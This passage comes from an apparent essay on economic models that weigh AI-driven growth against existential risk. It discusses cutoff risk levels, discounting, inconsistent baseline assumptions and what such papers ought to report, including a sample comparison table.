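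The fast-science row depends most on what AI does to the hazard. If AI leaves the hazard in place, the cutoff is almost the same as with no hazard (14.1%). If AI removes it, the cutoff rises by ten percentage points.

The values in the table are also relevant to Clancy's question of whether faster science is good in itself. At the standard discount rate, fast science is worth 347 years of consumption and steady progress 324, even though fast science carries nearly three times the hazard. With low discounting, steady progress is worth more, about 3,600 years against 2,400. Similarly, in one version of Clancy's model, if the tournament's experts are right about extinction risk, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' estimates, which are about 140 times lower, the future would have to be worth far more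 to justify slowing down.

### A baseline assembled by accident

Suppose a modeller takes 0.5% growth from a pessimistic paper on population and a treatment for ageing within 30 years from an optimistic review of medicine. With no background hazard and an otherwise constant population, the baseline is worth 369 years of consumption and the cutoff is 19.4%.

That number draws on two sources with conflicting assumptions. In one, research has nearly stopped producing advances, and in the other it produces the greatest medical advance in history. The treatment would also undermine the reason for slow growth, because longer lives would enlarge the population and supply many of the missing researchers. The conflict is easy to miss because the number lies between the 15.3% that results from the same treatment with 2% growth and the 32.3% that results from stagnation without the treatment.

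One reasonable defence of this combination is that growth might be slow *because* scientists have moved into medicine. According to the economic models Clancy reviews, rich societies may choose to trade growth for survival. A modeller who takes this view should also assume a lower background hazard, since a society that cares so much about survival would presumably spend more on preventing pandemics and wars.

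Bostrom's paper has a milder mismatch. He expects existential risk from sources other than AI to increase as powerful technologies emerge, but his main timing models keep the death rate at one in 40 until AI arrives. Those technologies would probably also save lives. His separate tests of lower death rates partly address this, and the models contain no extinction hazard that could distort the results. But the mismatch makes the world without AI sound worse than it would probably be.

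### What a paper should report

A table showing the two futures side by side is the most useful thing a paper can print. For Jones's 29.0%, it would look like this:

| Assumption | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person | 2% | 10% |
| Yearly death rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Yearly extinction hazard from other causes | None | None |
| Time preference minus birth rate | 1% | 1% |
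| When AI arrives | Never | Now |
| Total value, in years of today's consumption | 325 | 458 |

Such a table shows at a glance which rates AI changes, and those are the ones that need the most evidence. The two totals matter as well as the cutoff, because a reader can then replace one future and keep the other. A few further details would let others check the work:

- Time preference and the birth rate as separate numbers, not only the difference between them.
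- The units of consumption and the value of a year of life they imply, which accounts for Growiec and Prettner's very low cutoffs.
- The source and date of each rate, and whether the forecast behind it already includes gains from AI.
- Any date on which a rate changes, such as the arrival of a treatment for ageing, and what happens to existing AI systems if society turns down better ones.
- The story that connects the rates, with results for at least one other baseline built on a different story. Varying one rate at a time will not reveal a combination that makes no sense.
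- The code, with a record of corrections. When Houlden found the error in his calculation of the best pause, he left the original table in place, explained the mistake above it and linked to new code, so readers could see which results had changed.
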